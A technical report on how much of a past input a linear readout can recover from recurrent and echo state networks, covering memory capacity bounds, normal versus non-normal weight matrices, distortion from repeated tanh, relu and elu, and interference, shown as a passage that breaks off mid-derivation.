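# Linear decoding of past inputs from non-linear recurrent networks

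## What it means to read a past input from a network's state

In a recurrent neural network, neurons feed back into one another, so the network's activity at one moment depends on its activity the moment before. Its present activity therefore carries traces of earlier inputs. Neuroscientists have long considered such traces a possible basis of working memory, and engineers use them to predict and classify time series. Both groups face the question of how much of a past input an observer can recover from the network's current state.

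Whether a past input can be read from a network's state depends on how the observer reads it as well as on the network. Here the observer uses a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. The theory is nearly complete for linear networks without noise, and its main result is that N neurons can hold at most the equivalent of N past inputs. Most networks in use are non-linear and hold less. The linear result comes first because it is the baseline for measuring that loss.

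### The network and its readout

In the simplest case the input is a single number per time step. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, write the network as

h_t = f(W h_(t-1) + v s_t)

Here s_t is the input at time t, and h_t is the state, the vector of all N neuron activities. The N-by-N matrix W holds the recurrent weights. Its entry in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The input vector v holds the weight of the input to each neuron. The non-linearity f acts on each neuron separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and elu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones into the range from −1 to 0. If f returns its argument unchanged, the network is linear.

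At each step, the network adds the new input to the recycled old state and then applies f to the sum. The delay k is the number of steps between an input's entry and the readout, so an input at delay k has gone through f a total of k + 1 times, usually summed with other inputs.

Two assumptions simplify the mathematics. The first is that the inputs are independent draws from a single distribution with mean zero. The second is that the network has the echo state property, which means that the history of inputs alone determines the state, whatever state the network started from. A linear network has this property when its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of W, is below one. Researchers usually ensure this by adjusting the gain, a factor that scales all the recurrent weights.

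A linear readout for delay k estimates the old input s_(t-k) as uᵀh_t + a, with one weight per neuron in u and a constant a. Least squares picks the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

u = Γ^(-1) Cov(h_t, s_(t-k))

where Γ is the covariance matrix of the state. Putting these weights back into the error gives the share of the input's variance that the best readout recovers. This share is the linear decodability at delay k:

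m(k) = Cov(s_(t-k), h_t) Γ^(-1) Cov(h_t, s_(t-k)) / Var(s)

The formula gives an R squared, from 0 (nothing recovered) to 1 (perfect recovery). The covariances measure how strongly each neuron varies with the past input, and Γ^(-1) corrects for redundancy between neurons that vary together. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2020) proves the formula for any network with the echo state property, stationary inputs and states, and an invertible Γ. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of f, so the same measure applies to linear and non-linear networks.

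One reason to use a weighted sum, even though a more complex decoder could do better, is that it takes less computation to fit. *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) introduced a learning method that changes only the weights to the output units. Networks with fixed, usually random recurrent weights are known as echo state networks. Training one comes down to a linear regression, which avoids the difficulties of optimising recurrent weights by gradient descent, as *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) notes. *Empirical Boundaries of Reservoir Computing for Few-Shot Sequence Pattern Tasks* (Mallea, Nebot and Mugica, 2026) still takes this approach, fitting its readouts with a single closed-form expression that includes a penalty on large weights.

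Low linear decodability does not show that a network has destroyed a past input, because it measures only what a linear readout can recover. Suppose a neuron holds the cube of an input. A decoder that takes cube roots recovers the input exactly. A linear readout can only multiply the neuron's activity by a constant, and if the input follows a normal distribution, the best constant recovers 60 per cent of the input's variance. The other 40 per cent is still in the neuron, but recovering it requires a non-linear computation.

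### Inputs as directions in a linear network

In a linear network it is possible to see exactly where each input sits. Start from h_t = W h_(t-1) + v s_t and substitute the same equation for h_(t-1). The result is h_t = W² h_(t-2) + W v s_(t-1) + v s_t. Carrying on in this way gives

h_t = v s_t + W v s_(t-1) + W² v s_(t-2) + … = Σ W^k v s_(t-k)

Each past input multiplies its own fixed vector: v for the newest input, Wv for the one before it, and W^k v for the one k steps back. The state is the sum of these products, and reading one input means separating its direction from the others.

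For example, if a network of two neurons starts at rest and receives s_1 and then s_2, its state is h_2 = v s_2 + Wv s_1. This gives two equations in the two unknowns s_1 and s_2, which have a unique solution exactly when v and Wv are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other.

If v = (1, 0) and W has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25), then Wv = (0.5, 0.5), which is not a multiple of v. With inputs s_1 = 0.6 and s_2 = −0.2, the state is (0.6, 0) after the first step and (0.1, 0.3) after the second. Twice the second neuron's final value is 0.6, the first input. The first neuron's final value minus the second's is −0.2, the second input. The readout weights (0, 2) and (1, −1) also recover the first and second inputs, respectively, for any other pair.

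Now let W be half the identity matrix and v = (1, 1). Then Wv = (0.5, 0.5) is a multiple of v, so both neurons end up with the same value, s_2 + 0.5 s_1, which is 0.1 for the inputs above. The inputs 0.2 and 0 also leave both neurons at 0.1, so no decoder, linear or not, can distinguish the two histories.

Exact recovery in the first example relied on there being only two inputs. In an endless stream, ever older inputs crowd into the same two-dimensional space. Tiňo and Rodan (2012), in *Short Term Memory Quantifications in Input-Driven Linear Dynamical Systems*, derive the decodability for this case, on their way to a comparison with Fisher memory, a measure designed for noisy states. The covariance between the state and the input at delay k is Var(s) W^k v. The state covariance is Var(s) G, where G is the sum of W^k v (W^k v)ᵀ over all k. The variances cancel, and what remains is

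m(k) = (W^k v)ᵀ G^(-1) W^k v

For the two-neuron network with v = (1, 0), this is 0.98 for the newest input, then 0.55, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.03 for the four before it. Even the newest input is no longer perfectly readable, because remnants of older inputs overlap with it.

The matrix G^(-1) corrects for that overlap as well as any linear method can. In *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing*, Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues (2025) describe a readout that takes less computation and needs no training. It reverses k steps of the recurrent matrix and compares the result with the input weights. They note that this is suboptimal unless the directions v, Wv, W²v and so on are perpendicular to one another.

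### Memory capacity and why it stops at N

In the two-neuron example, the decodabilities over all delays sum to exactly 2, the number of neurons. Jaeger called this sum memory capacity and proved that it never exceeds N for independent inputs. In *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*, he starts the sum at k = 1. This report follows Gonon and colleagues, who start at k = 0 to include the present input, which can raise a network's total by as much as one.

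The bound also holds for non-linear networks. Gonon and colleagues prove this by replacing the N neurons with N new coordinates, which are weighted sums of the neurons chosen to be uncorrelated and have variance one. This is possible when Γ is invertible, and it doesn't change what a linear readout can compute, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. m(k) is then the sum of the N squared correlations between each new coordinate and the input at delay k.

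Independent inputs behave like perpendicular axes, so the squared correlation between a coordinate and the input at one delay is the squared length of the coordinate's projection onto one axis. By Pythagoras, the squared correlations over all delays add up to at most the squared length of the coordinate itself, which is its variance, one. The total over all N coordinates is therefore at most N.

In a linear network, each coordinate of the state is a linear combination of past inputs, so its projections onto the input axes account for all of its variance, and the total reaches the bound of exactly N. In a non-linear network, part of the variance usually goes into squares, products and other non-linear functions of the inputs, which lie off those axes, so the total is below N.

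For linear networks the algebra is shorter still. Summing m(k) over all delays gives the trace of G^(-1)G, which is the trace of the N-by-N identity matrix, or N. The only requirement is that G has an inverse. It has one when the vectors

v, Wv, W²v, …, W^(N−1)v

are linearly independent, which is the two-neuron condition extended to N neurons. Control theorists know the matrix with these columns as the controllability matrix, because its rank is the number of dimensions of the state space into which inputs can steer the system. Jaeger had shown that full rank and full capacity go together. Gonon and colleagues proved the more general statement that the memory capacity of a linear network with independent inputs equals the rank, whatever the rank is. Their proof assumes that W, restricted to the space these vectors span, is diagonalisable and has no zero eigenvalues.

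Full rank is easy to get. A diagonalisable W gives full rank if its eigenvalues are all different and v has a component along every eigenvector. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of Recurrent Networks*, point out that weights drawn independently from any continuous distribution give full capacity with probability one. They also prove that, once W and v meet the condition, v has no effect on decodability at any individual delay, so in a linear network W alone determines the forgetting curve, the graph of m(k) against k. In a non-linear network, even the size of the input weights affects the capacity.

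Curves with the same total can have very different shapes. A single linear neuron with recurrent weight w has m(k) = w^(2k)(1 − w²), which sums to one for any w between −1 and 1. With w = 0.5, the newest input scores 0.75 and the one before it 0.19. With w = 0.9, the newest scores only 0.19, and the rest of the capacity is spread over a long tail. Jaeger's tutorial reports the same trade-off in a linear network of 400 neurons. At a spectral radius of 0.999, the tail reached far beyond 400 steps, but even the most recent inputs scored only about 0.5. Another of Jaeger's theorems shows that a linear network cannot recall a longer delay better than a shorter one.

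All of this depends on the inputs being independent. If successive inputs are correlated, the previous input can be partly inferred from the latest one, so the measured capacity overstates the network's memory. Gonon and colleagues fed correlated inputs to a linear network of 15 neurons, whose capacity for independent inputs is 15. The measured capacity rose steadily as they strengthened the correlation.

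### Normal and non-normal matrices, and four networks

Networks that satisfy the rank condition can still arrange their inputs very differently, and this arrangement matters once f is non-linear. Researchers usually classify these networks by a property of W.

A matrix W is normal if it commutes with its transpose (WWᵀ = WᵀW). Equivalently, it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, which may be complex. Symmetric matrices are normal, and so are orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and therefore preserve the length of every vector, as rotations do. Other matrices are non-normal. The smallest example is the weight matrix of two neurons whose only connection, with weight 1, runs from the first to the second. Its WWᵀ has a single 1 in the lower right corner, while its WᵀW has a single 1 in the upper left.

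Four networks recur in comparisons between linear and non-linear memory. In the table, g is the gain and the last column gives the memory capacity in the linear case without noise.

| Network | Recurrent matrix W | Input vector v | Type | Linear capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | g times the identity: each neuron feeds only itself | all ones | normal | 1 |
| Random orthogonal | g times a random orthogonal matrix | random | normal | N |
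| Chain | weight g from each neuron to the next | first neuron only | non-normal | N |
| Ring | a chain with an added weight g from last neuron to first | first neuron only | normal | N |

In the identity network, W^k v is always a multiple of v, so the rank is one. All N neurons carry the same fading sum of past inputs, and the network stores no more than a single neuron would. With a gain of one, the identity matrix is also orthogonal, so preserving lengths is not enough for a good memory, and the vectors W^k v must also point in different directions.

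Kleyko and colleagues build the random orthogonal network by drawing a matrix of normally distributed numbers and keeping the orthogonal factor of its QR decomposition, which turns the matrix's columns into perpendicular unit vectors. Each step then rotates the state, and every input ends up spread over all the neurons. The directions of successive inputs are not exactly perpendicular, and the rotation never discards anything. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004) observe in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* that inputs older than N steps can therefore interfere with recent ones unless the gain has shrunk them first.

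The chain is a delay line. Each input enters at the first neuron, moves one neuron along per step and drops off the end. With weights of one, the state is a list of the last N inputs, and the readout for delay k is neuron k + 1. Decodability is therefore one for delays 0 to N − 1 and zero for longer delays. The theorem of Gonon and colleagues does not cover the chain, because all its eigenvalues are zero, but the capacity follows directly from the list. A gain below one leaves the decodability perfect, but White and colleagues point out that the readout weights must then grow to compensate for the fading signal. At the far end of a chain of 100 neurons, the required weight is about 2.7 for a gain of 0.99 and about 34,000 for a gain of 0.9.

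Connecting the end of the chain back to its start makes a ring and turns the non-normal matrix into a normal one. An input that reaches the end now returns to the start and adds to a newer input. How much this reduces decodability depends on the gain g. For a linear ring of N neurons, Ballarin and colleagues show that the decodability is exactly 1 − g^(2N) for each of the first N delays, g^(2N) times that for each of the next N, and so on. With 100 neurons and a gain of 0.9, the returning signal is negligible and the ring performs like the chain. At a gain of 0.99, the decodability is 0.87 for each of the last 100 inputs and 0.12 for each of the 100 before them.

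If a sequence has no more inputs than the network has neurons, no input circulates back to where it entered. Orhan and Pitkow fed 100 inputs into linear, noiseless networks of 100 neurons, and a linear decoder reconstructed the first input perfectly from the final state. Their comparison of chain and orthogonal networks becomes interesting only once they add noise or a non-linearity.

### Why simulated linear networks seem to forget

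In computer simulations, the measured capacity is likely to fall short of the theoretical value. Jaeger's tutorial reports a random linear network of 400 neurons with a measured capacity of about 120, which he attributed to rounding errors that build up over the updates. A nearly orthogonal matrix of the same size came close to the full 400. Many later studies took such shortfalls for real differences between architectures and tried to find the sparsity or weight distribution with the best memory. Ballarin and colleagues showed that much of this work rested on a numerical artefact, since nearly all the linear networks in question have a capacity of exactly N.

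Ballarin and colleagues tested the textbook formula for m(k) with 100 neurons and a spectral radius of 0.9. It gave totals between 68 and 76 for several kinds of random matrix, although the true value is 100 in each case. The error arises because the vectors W^k v get shorter as k grows and also line up with the earlier ones, so each adds less that is new. For ordinary random matrices, they found that the new part shrinks faster than exponentially. It closely follows the running product of the eigenvalues' sizes, taken from largest to smallest, and a typical random matrix has many small eigenvalues. After about 70 steps the new part falls below 2.2 × 10^(−16), the limit of standard double-precision arithmetic. Software then treats it as zero, and the remaining directions drop out of the calculation. The eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix all have the same size, so its directions stay distinct,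 and the textbook formula gave the correct total of 100.

Estimating capacity from a simulated input stream introduces the opposite error, an overestimate, because with finite data, chance correlations between the state and old inputs look like memory. For N neurons and a stream of T steps, the excess at delay k is roughly N/(T − k), so 100 neurons and 1,000 steps give an estimate of about 0.125 at a delay of 200, even if the true value is practically zero. Summed over hundreds of delays, these excesses can push the estimated total above N.

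Ballarin and colleagues propose a remedy that avoids inverting G. They collect the directions W^k v in one matrix, take its singular value decomposition (a factorisation into perpendicular directions and their strengths) and compute the decodabilities from the perpendicular directions alone. The choice of input vector v makes no difference in theory, so they can average over many random choices to reduce the remaining error. The method recovered the full 100 for every matrix they tried.

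They call the gap purely numerical, which is right as a statement about the theorem but doesn't mean the missing capacity is usable. Twenty years earlier, White and colleagues had concluded that the full capacity of random Gaussian matrices is unusable in large networks, because reading it out requires exponentially large weights. Such large weights magnify even the slightest disturbance in the state, and rounding error is the mildest disturbance in a real system. Mallea and colleagues still describe the gap as a limitation in practice, though their linear network copied short symbol sequences without error.

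The gap also makes it harder to test the effect of non-linearity. If a random network with tanh neurons scores well below N, some of the shortfall may come from the computer's arithmetic and would also appear in the linear version of the network. Chains, rings and random orthogonal networks are safer test cases because, with a gain near one, their linear versions reach N, or very nearly, on an ordinary computer.

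## How repeated non-linearity distorts a single signal

A linear chain holds its last N inputs perfectly because each input travels down the chain without mixing with the others. If every neuron also applies a non-linearity f, the inputs still stay separate, so any loss in reading them comes from f alone. Distortion is the change in a signal when f acts on it repeatedly with no other input present. Most networks also mix inputs from different times, which causes a second kind of loss called interference.

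Take a chain with all weights equal to one. An input s at delay k sits in neuron k + 1 and has gone through f a total of n = k + 1 times, so the neuron holds

y_n = f(f(…f(s)…))

Orhan and Pitkow use this expression to argue that a linear readout can't be perfect but may be reasonably accurate if f is not "too non-linear". The definition of linear decodability gives the readout's exact accuracy for a given f and distribution of inputs, so there is no need to simulate a network.

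### The calculation

Because the inputs are independent, the neurons of the chain are independent of one another too, and only neuron k + 1 carries any trace of s. The formula for m(k) then reduces to a squared correlation:

R² = Cov(s, y_n)² / (Var(s) Var(y_n))

In what follows, s has a standard normal distribution, so Var(s) = 1 and only two quantities remain to be found.

A result from signal processing makes the covariance easier to compute. Demir and Björnson (2020) explain in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems* that the output of any non-linearity equals its input times a unique constant B, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the input. For a normally distributed input, B is the average slope of the non-linearity. When Var(s) = 1, B is also the covariance between s and y_n, so R² = B² / Var(y_n).

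### Relu: one loss, then none

Relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half, so B = 1/2. The output has a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and a mean square of 1/2. Its variance is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.34, and

R² = 0.25 / 0.34 ≈ 0.73

A second application changes nothing, since the first one left no negative numbers. R² is 0.73 at every delay.

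The best linear readout multiplies the neuron's activity by 1.47 and subtracts 0.59. The neuron outputs zero for every negative input, so the readout estimates them all as −0.59. The readout also distorts positive inputs, even though the neuron preserves them exactly, turning 0.1 into −0.44 and 2 into 2.35. One line has to fit both halves of the distribution, and the zeros pull it away from the line that would fit the positive half.

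### Tanh: the sign survives

The slope of tanh at x is 1 − tanh²(x). For a standard normal input, the mean of tanh² is 0.394, so the mean slope B is 0.606. The mean output is zero, so the output variance is also 0.394, and R² after one application is 0.606² / 0.394, or 0.93.

To see what further applications do, start from the series tanh(x) = x − x³/3 + …, which describes tanh well near zero. Each application shrinks the signal a little, and it shrinks large values proportionally more than small ones. The pattern becomes simple if one follows 1/x² in place of x. Substituting the series shows that each application adds about 2/3 to 1/x², so after n of them

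1/y_n² ≈ 1/s² + 2n/3

For large n, the second term swamps the first unless s is very close to zero. What remains is

y_n ≈ sign(s) √(3/(2n))

Etingof (2025) proves the general rule in *Iterating sine, equivalence classes of variable changes*. If a function is approximately x − αx^(r+1) near zero, with α positive, then applying it n times to a small positive number gives approximately (αrn)^(−1/r) for large n. For tanh, α = 1/3 and r = 2. The rule also holds for larger starting values, because tanh soon makes them small.

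Finch (2024) derives the next terms for tanh in *What Do sin(x) and arcsinh(x) Have in Common?*. The starting value first appears in a term of order n^(−3/2), which is far smaller than the leading term. After 100 applications of tanh, inputs of 1 and 2 have shrunk to 0.1212 and 0.1217, while an input of 0.1 has shrunk only to 0.077.

Rescaling a neuron's activity doesn't affect R², so we can ignore the factor √(3/(2n)) and treat y_n as sign(s) in the limit. The covariance of s with its sign is the average of |s|, which is √(2/π), and the variance of the sign is 1. R² therefore tends to 2/π, about 0.64. Demir and Björnson obtain the same covariance for a one-bit quantiser, which records only whether its input is positive or negative. In the limit, a linear readout of a tanh chain also distinguishes only the input's sign, estimating every positive input as 0.80 and every negative one as −0.80.

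Convergence to this limit is slow. Inputs with magnitude below about √(3/(2n)) are not yet mapped to nearly the same magnitude as the others, and their share of the distribution falls only as 1/√n. The gap between R² and 2/π shrinks at about the same rate.

Keeping the signal in the "linear region" of tanh, usually taken to be values between -0.5 and 0.5, delays this flattening but doesn't prevent it. Goudarzi, Shabani and Stefanovic (2015) point out in *Exploring Transfer Function Nonlinearity in Echo State Networks* that the slope of tanh is constant only at zero and changes quickly inside that region. Applying tanh once reduces 0.5 only slightly, to 0.46, but applying it ten times reduces it to 0.30.

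### Elu: a slow turn into relu

Elu leaves positive inputs unchanged and maps a negative input x to e^x − 1. If a negative input is −w, one application turns w into 1 − e^(−w), whose series starts w − w²/2. This fits Etingof's rule with α = 1/2 and r = 1, so after n applications a negative input is close to −2/n when n is large. Finch's expansion has the same leading term.

After one application R² is 0.94, slightly above the value for tanh. With each further application, negative values shrink towards zero, so the neuron's activity approaches the output of relu and R² falls towards 0.73. Positive inputs keep their full size, while negative inputs all end up close to zero and differ less and less from one another.

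The table gives R² for all three functions at a gain of one. Beyond the first application, the averages for tanh and elu have no simple formula, so the values come from numerical integration.

| Applications of f | Relu | Tanh | Elu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Limit | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

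Elu drops below tanh after the second application because its negative side shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of applications, while tanh shrinks only as 1/√n. Tanh eventually does worse than elu because it flattens both the positive and negative sides.

A chain of 100 neurons has a memory capacity of 100 if it is linear, 73 with relu, about 75 with tanh and about 76 with elu. Distortion alone thus removes about a quarter of the linear memory in each non-linear chain when the inputs have a standard deviation of 1. A tanh chain distorts weaker inputs less. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the term 1/s² is typically a hundred times larger, and R² is still 0.95 after 100 applications of tanh.

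### Distortion without loss of information

As with the cubed input earlier, a low R² need not mean that the input is lost. Tanh is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs give different outputs, so without noise a decoder can recover s exactly for any n by applying the inverse function n times. The same holds for elu, which is also one-to-one.

In *Information Loss in Static Nonlinearities*, Geiger, Feldbauer and Kubin (2011) define information loss as the uncertainty about the input that remains once the output is known. This loss is zero for any one-to-one function, such as tanh. They also prove that the losses of successive functions add up, so applying tanh a hundred times still loses no information.

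This is also why the remainder in the Bussgang decomposition differs from noise. It is uncorrelated with s but still a function of s, as Demir and Björnson stress. A linear readout has to treat it as an error, but a non-linear decoder can use it.

Relu is many-to-one, since every negative input gives zero. Geiger and colleagues note that the information loss is infinite for a function that is constant over an interval, because no finite number of digits would restore the exact input. The loss is less severe when measured by squared error. The best possible decoder recovers positive inputs exactly and outputs −0.80, the average negative input, for every zero. It is wrong only for negative inputs, where its mean squared error is 1 − 2/π, or 0.36. Averaged over all inputs, the error is 0.18, which gives an R² of 0.82.

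A linear readout of relu misses 0.27 of the variance. By this calculation, relu has destroyed 0.18 of it, and the remaining 0.09 is lost because the readout is linear. *A Remark on Channels with Transceiver Distortion* (2016) makes the same distinction for communication channels, where the loss due to linear processing is the loss from replacing the best estimator of any kind with the best linear one.

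### How gain changes the picture

So far each neuron has passed on its activity with weight one. With a gain of g, every neuron after the first computes f(gx) from its predecessor's activity x. For relu this only rescales the positive values, so R² stays at 0.73 for any positive gain. For tanh, a gain of one separates two kinds of behaviour.

The long-run behaviour depends on the fixed points, the values that satisfy x = tanh(gx) and so pass along the chain unchanged. Zero is always one of them. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) proves that zero is the only stable state up to a gain of one in a recurrent unit that feeds its own activity back through tanh. Above one, zero becomes unstable and two stable fixed points appear, one positive and one negative. The activity approaches the one with the same sign as its starting value. *Precision, Stability,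 and Generalization* (2024) shows that if a constant is added inside tanh and three fixed points still exist, the outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable.

At a gain of 2, the stable points are at about ±0.96. Every nonzero input ends up near the stable point with the same sign, so R² again tends to 2/π. Convergence is fast this time because the distance to the stable point shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, and R² falls to 0.64 after ten applications. At a gain of 1.01, which Orhan and Pitkow used for their simulated chain, the stable points are at about ±0.17 and convergence is much slower. The same calculation gives an R² of 0.68 for tanh after 100 applications.

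With elu, a gain above one makes positive values grow without bound while negative ones settle at a fixed point. The negative values become negligible relative to the positive ones, and R² falls to 0.73, the same as with relu.

Below a gain of one, the trace decays towards zero, roughly in proportion to g^n. This is the best case for a noiseless linear readout, because the shrinking signal moves into the range where tanh is almost linear, and further applications change its size but hardly its shape. R² therefore levels off at about 0.85 for a gain of 0.9 and about 0.92 for a gain of 0.5, well above the limit of 0.64 for a gain of one. Elu also benefits, with R² levelling off at about 0.79 for a gain of 0.9.

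Noise reverses the ranking of the two gains. Suppose the readout receives each neuron's activity with an added error of standard deviation 0.01, and the input of interest is 50 steps old. At a gain of 0.9, the trace is less distorted, but its standard deviation is only 0.002, smaller than the error, and R² drops from 0.85 to about 0.03. At a gain of one, the trace is still much larger than the error, and R² remains at about 0.74.

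Noise that enters at every step is a reason to set the gain above one. *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons* (Toyoizumi, 2012) analyses a chain of layers in which each neuron averages the activity of the layer before, adds noise and applies a function such as tanh. When the gain is below one, the average activity decays however many neurons each layer has. When it is above one, the pull towards the nearer fixed point removes part of the noise at every step, so the errors don't accumulate. But such a chain transmits at most one bit about each input, which is its sign.

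When the gain is above one, a computer's rounding alone can make the lost detail unrecoverable. At a gain of 2, inputs of 1 and 2 both approach 0.96, and each step cuts the difference between them to about a sixth. After about twenty steps, double-precision rounding gives the neuron the same value for both inputs, so no decoder can tell them apart, even though tanh is one-to-one.

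## When inputs from different times interfere

Unlike the chain, most networks combine inputs from different times before applying f. Interference is how much the inputs from other times worsen the decoding of a given past input.

A linear readout can exactly recover linearly mixed inputs if the network stores them along independent directions. If the network squeezes its inputs into too few directions, it loses some of them even without a non-linearity. When the non-linearity f acts on a sum of inputs, it creates products of those inputs, which a linear readout has no general way to remove.

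### Mixing that the readout undoes

Take two neurons and let W be a rotation by 90 degrees, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Let the input vector be v = (1, 1)/√2. If the network is linear and starts at rest, its state after two inputs is

h_2 = ((s_2 − s_1)/√2, (s_2 + s_1)/√2)

Each neuron holds both inputs in equal strength, so decoding either input from one neuron gives an R² of only 0.5. Using both neurons recovers both inputs exactly, because the second activity minus the first is √2 s_1 and their sum is √2 s_2. For s_1 = 0.6 and s_2 = −0.2, the state is (−0.57, 0.28), and dividing the difference of 0.85 by √2 gives s_1 = 0.6.

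The directions v and Wv are perpendicular here, so the readout needs no correction for overlap. Kleyko and colleagues measured how much that correction matters when a linear network with a random orthogonal W recalls symbols. With 256 neurons and eight possible symbols, readouts that included an estimate of the inverse covariance were much more accurate than one that compared the state directly with the input weights. With 128 possible symbols, the difference was small.

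Some authors call overlap of this kind interference. In *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, Ganguli studies how much the state of a noisy linear network reveals about brief pulses of input. The quantity J_kl measures the interference between the traces of two pulses that entered k and l steps ago. It is zero in a chain, where each pulse occupies its own neuron. Without noise, a non-zero J_kl does not make a linear readout less accurate as long as the directions of the traces are independent, so it doesn't count as interference in the sense used here.

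### Too few directions

The identity network, where each neuron feeds only itself, shows what happens when the directions coincide. With a gain of one and no non-linearity, every neuron holds the same number after 100 inputs:

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_100

The covariance of this sum with any one input is Var(s), and the variance of the sum is 100 Var(s). The squared correlation is therefore

R² = Var(s)² / (Var(s) · 100 Var(s)) = 1/100

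The best linear readout estimates every input as one hundredth of the sum. If the sum is 20, it returns 0.2 for each input. The decodabilities of the 100 inputs add up to one, which is the rank of the network.

Orhan and Pitkow use this network to explain why non-linear normal networks should suffer from interference. After N steps, each neuron holds

f(f(… f(f(s_1) + s_2) …) + s_N)

They point out that each signal is distorted by repeated applications of f and mixed with signals from other times, and that a similar argument holds for random orthogonal networks. The expression is correct, but the example combines two causes of loss. Even without f, the identity network loses 99 per cent of each input's variance. A linear decoder can recover all 100 inputs exactly from a linear random orthogonal network of the same size, so any interference in the non-linear version must come from f.

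Neurons that feed only themselves, as in the identity network, can still keep inputs from different times separate if their recurrent weights differ. For two such neurons with weights 0.5 and 0.9 and the same v = (1, 1), the linear state after two inputs is (s_2 + 0.5 s_1, s_2 + 0.9 s_1). The difference between the neurons is 0.4 s_1, so the readout recovers s_1 exactly. W is still diagonal, and therefore normal, but v and Wv now point in different directions.

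A linear readout can recover at most N independent inputs, but Ganguli describes a non-linear decoder that can recover more if most inputs are zero. Among the input histories consistent with the state, the decoder selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If a fraction q of the inputs is non-zero, the number of recoverable inputs grows as N/(q log(1/q)), which can exceed N. The method works best when the directions W^k v are as random and uncorrelated as possible. Ganguli notes that a scaled orthogonal W achieves this, while a random Gaussian W or all-to-all connections do not. No such decoder could recover the individual inputs to the identity network, because its state consists of a single number.

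### Products of inputs

Now put a non-linearity back into the rotating network. After the first step both neurons hold a = f(s_1/√2). The rotation turns (a, a) into (−a, a), and the second input adds b = s_2/√2 to each neuron. Applying f gives

h_2 = (f(b − a), f(b + a))

In the linear network, the difference between the neurons isolated the older input. To see what it contains now, take f(x) = x − x³/3, the start of the series for tanh. Expanding the cubes gives

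f(b + a) − f(b − a) = 2a − (2/3)a³ − 2ab²

The first term is the signal. The second depends only on a, and this kind of distortion also occurs without mixing. The last term is interference, because the newer input changes how strongly the older one appears in the difference.

The effect is large with the full tanh function. When a = 0.5, which corresponds to s_1 = 0.78, the difference falls from 0.92 at b = 0 to 0.76 at b = 0.5. If both inputs are standard normal, the best linear readout for s_1 multiplies the difference by about 1.27. The table shows this readout's estimate of s_1 = 0.78 as the newer input grows.

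| Newer input s_2 | b | Difference between neurons | Estimate of s_1 (true value 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2.83 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A large b pushes both neurons onto the flat part of tanh. When b = 2, their activities are 0.91 and 0.99, which differ much less than b + a and b − a do. A readout with fixed weights can't compensate, because the right multiplier depends on s_2. Including the neurons' sum in the readout doesn't help either. For the cubic f, the sum is 2b − (2/3)b³ − 2a²b, which has no ab² term to cancel the one in the difference.

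The two-neuron chain has no such term. With a weight of one, its state is

h_2 = (f(s_2), f(f(s_1)))

Even so, the chain has little advantage in this small example. For standard normal inputs and tanh, numerical integration gives an R² for s_1 of 0.88 in the rotating network and 0.90 in the chain. For s_2, the rotating network does better, with about 0.97 against 0.93. Its input vector splits each input between two neurons, so each neuron receives a weaker signal and distorts it less. This roughly offsets the loss of accuracy from the cross terms.

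Whether products appear depends on how the input enters the network as well as on W. If the same 90-degree rotation receives its input through v = (1, 0), the first input moves entirely from neuron one to neuron two before the second input arrives. The state after two steps is then exactly that of the chain, although W is still orthogonal. Conversely, if the input enters both neurons of the chain, its second neuron holds f(s_2 + f(s_1)), which contains products. Because f acts on each neuron separately, the outcome depends on which signals share a neuron when f is applied. Rotating the coordinate axes can therefore affect a linear readout here, although it makes no difference in a linear network.

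### Interference need not destroy information

Because tanh is one-to-one, a non-linear decoder can still recover s_1 from the rotating tanh network. Applying the inverse of tanh to each neuron gives b − a and b + a. Half their difference is a, and applying the inverse of tanh to a gives s_1 exactly.

Extra neurons can also let a linear readout remove products. Add two neurons to the rotating network that receive half the total input of the original pair and send nothing back. They hold f((b − a)/2) and f((b + a)/2). For the cubic f,

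8 f(x/2) − f(x) = 3x

so a linear combination of the four neurons equals 6a exactly, with no trace of b. With tanh the cancellation is only approximate. For a = 0.5, the same combination changes from 2.99 to 2.94 as b rises from 0 to 0.5. That is a drop of 2 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the original difference.

The improvement requires four neurons to read two inputs, and its large weights of opposite sign magnify any noise. It works because the same product appears in several neurons in different proportions, so the decoder can cancel it by subtracting one copy from another. The two-neuron network can't do this because it has no second copy.

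### Splitting the state into a linear part and a remainder

Expanding f by hand becomes impractical for a long stream of inputs and many neurons. A general method splits the state into a part that is linear in each past input and everything else:

h_t = mean + Σ c_k s_(t-k) + r_t

Here c_k is a vector with one entry per neuron, and r_t is a remainder that is uncorrelated with every past input. Since the inputs are independent, each coefficient can be computed separately:

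c_k = Cov(h_t, s_(t-k)) / Var(s)

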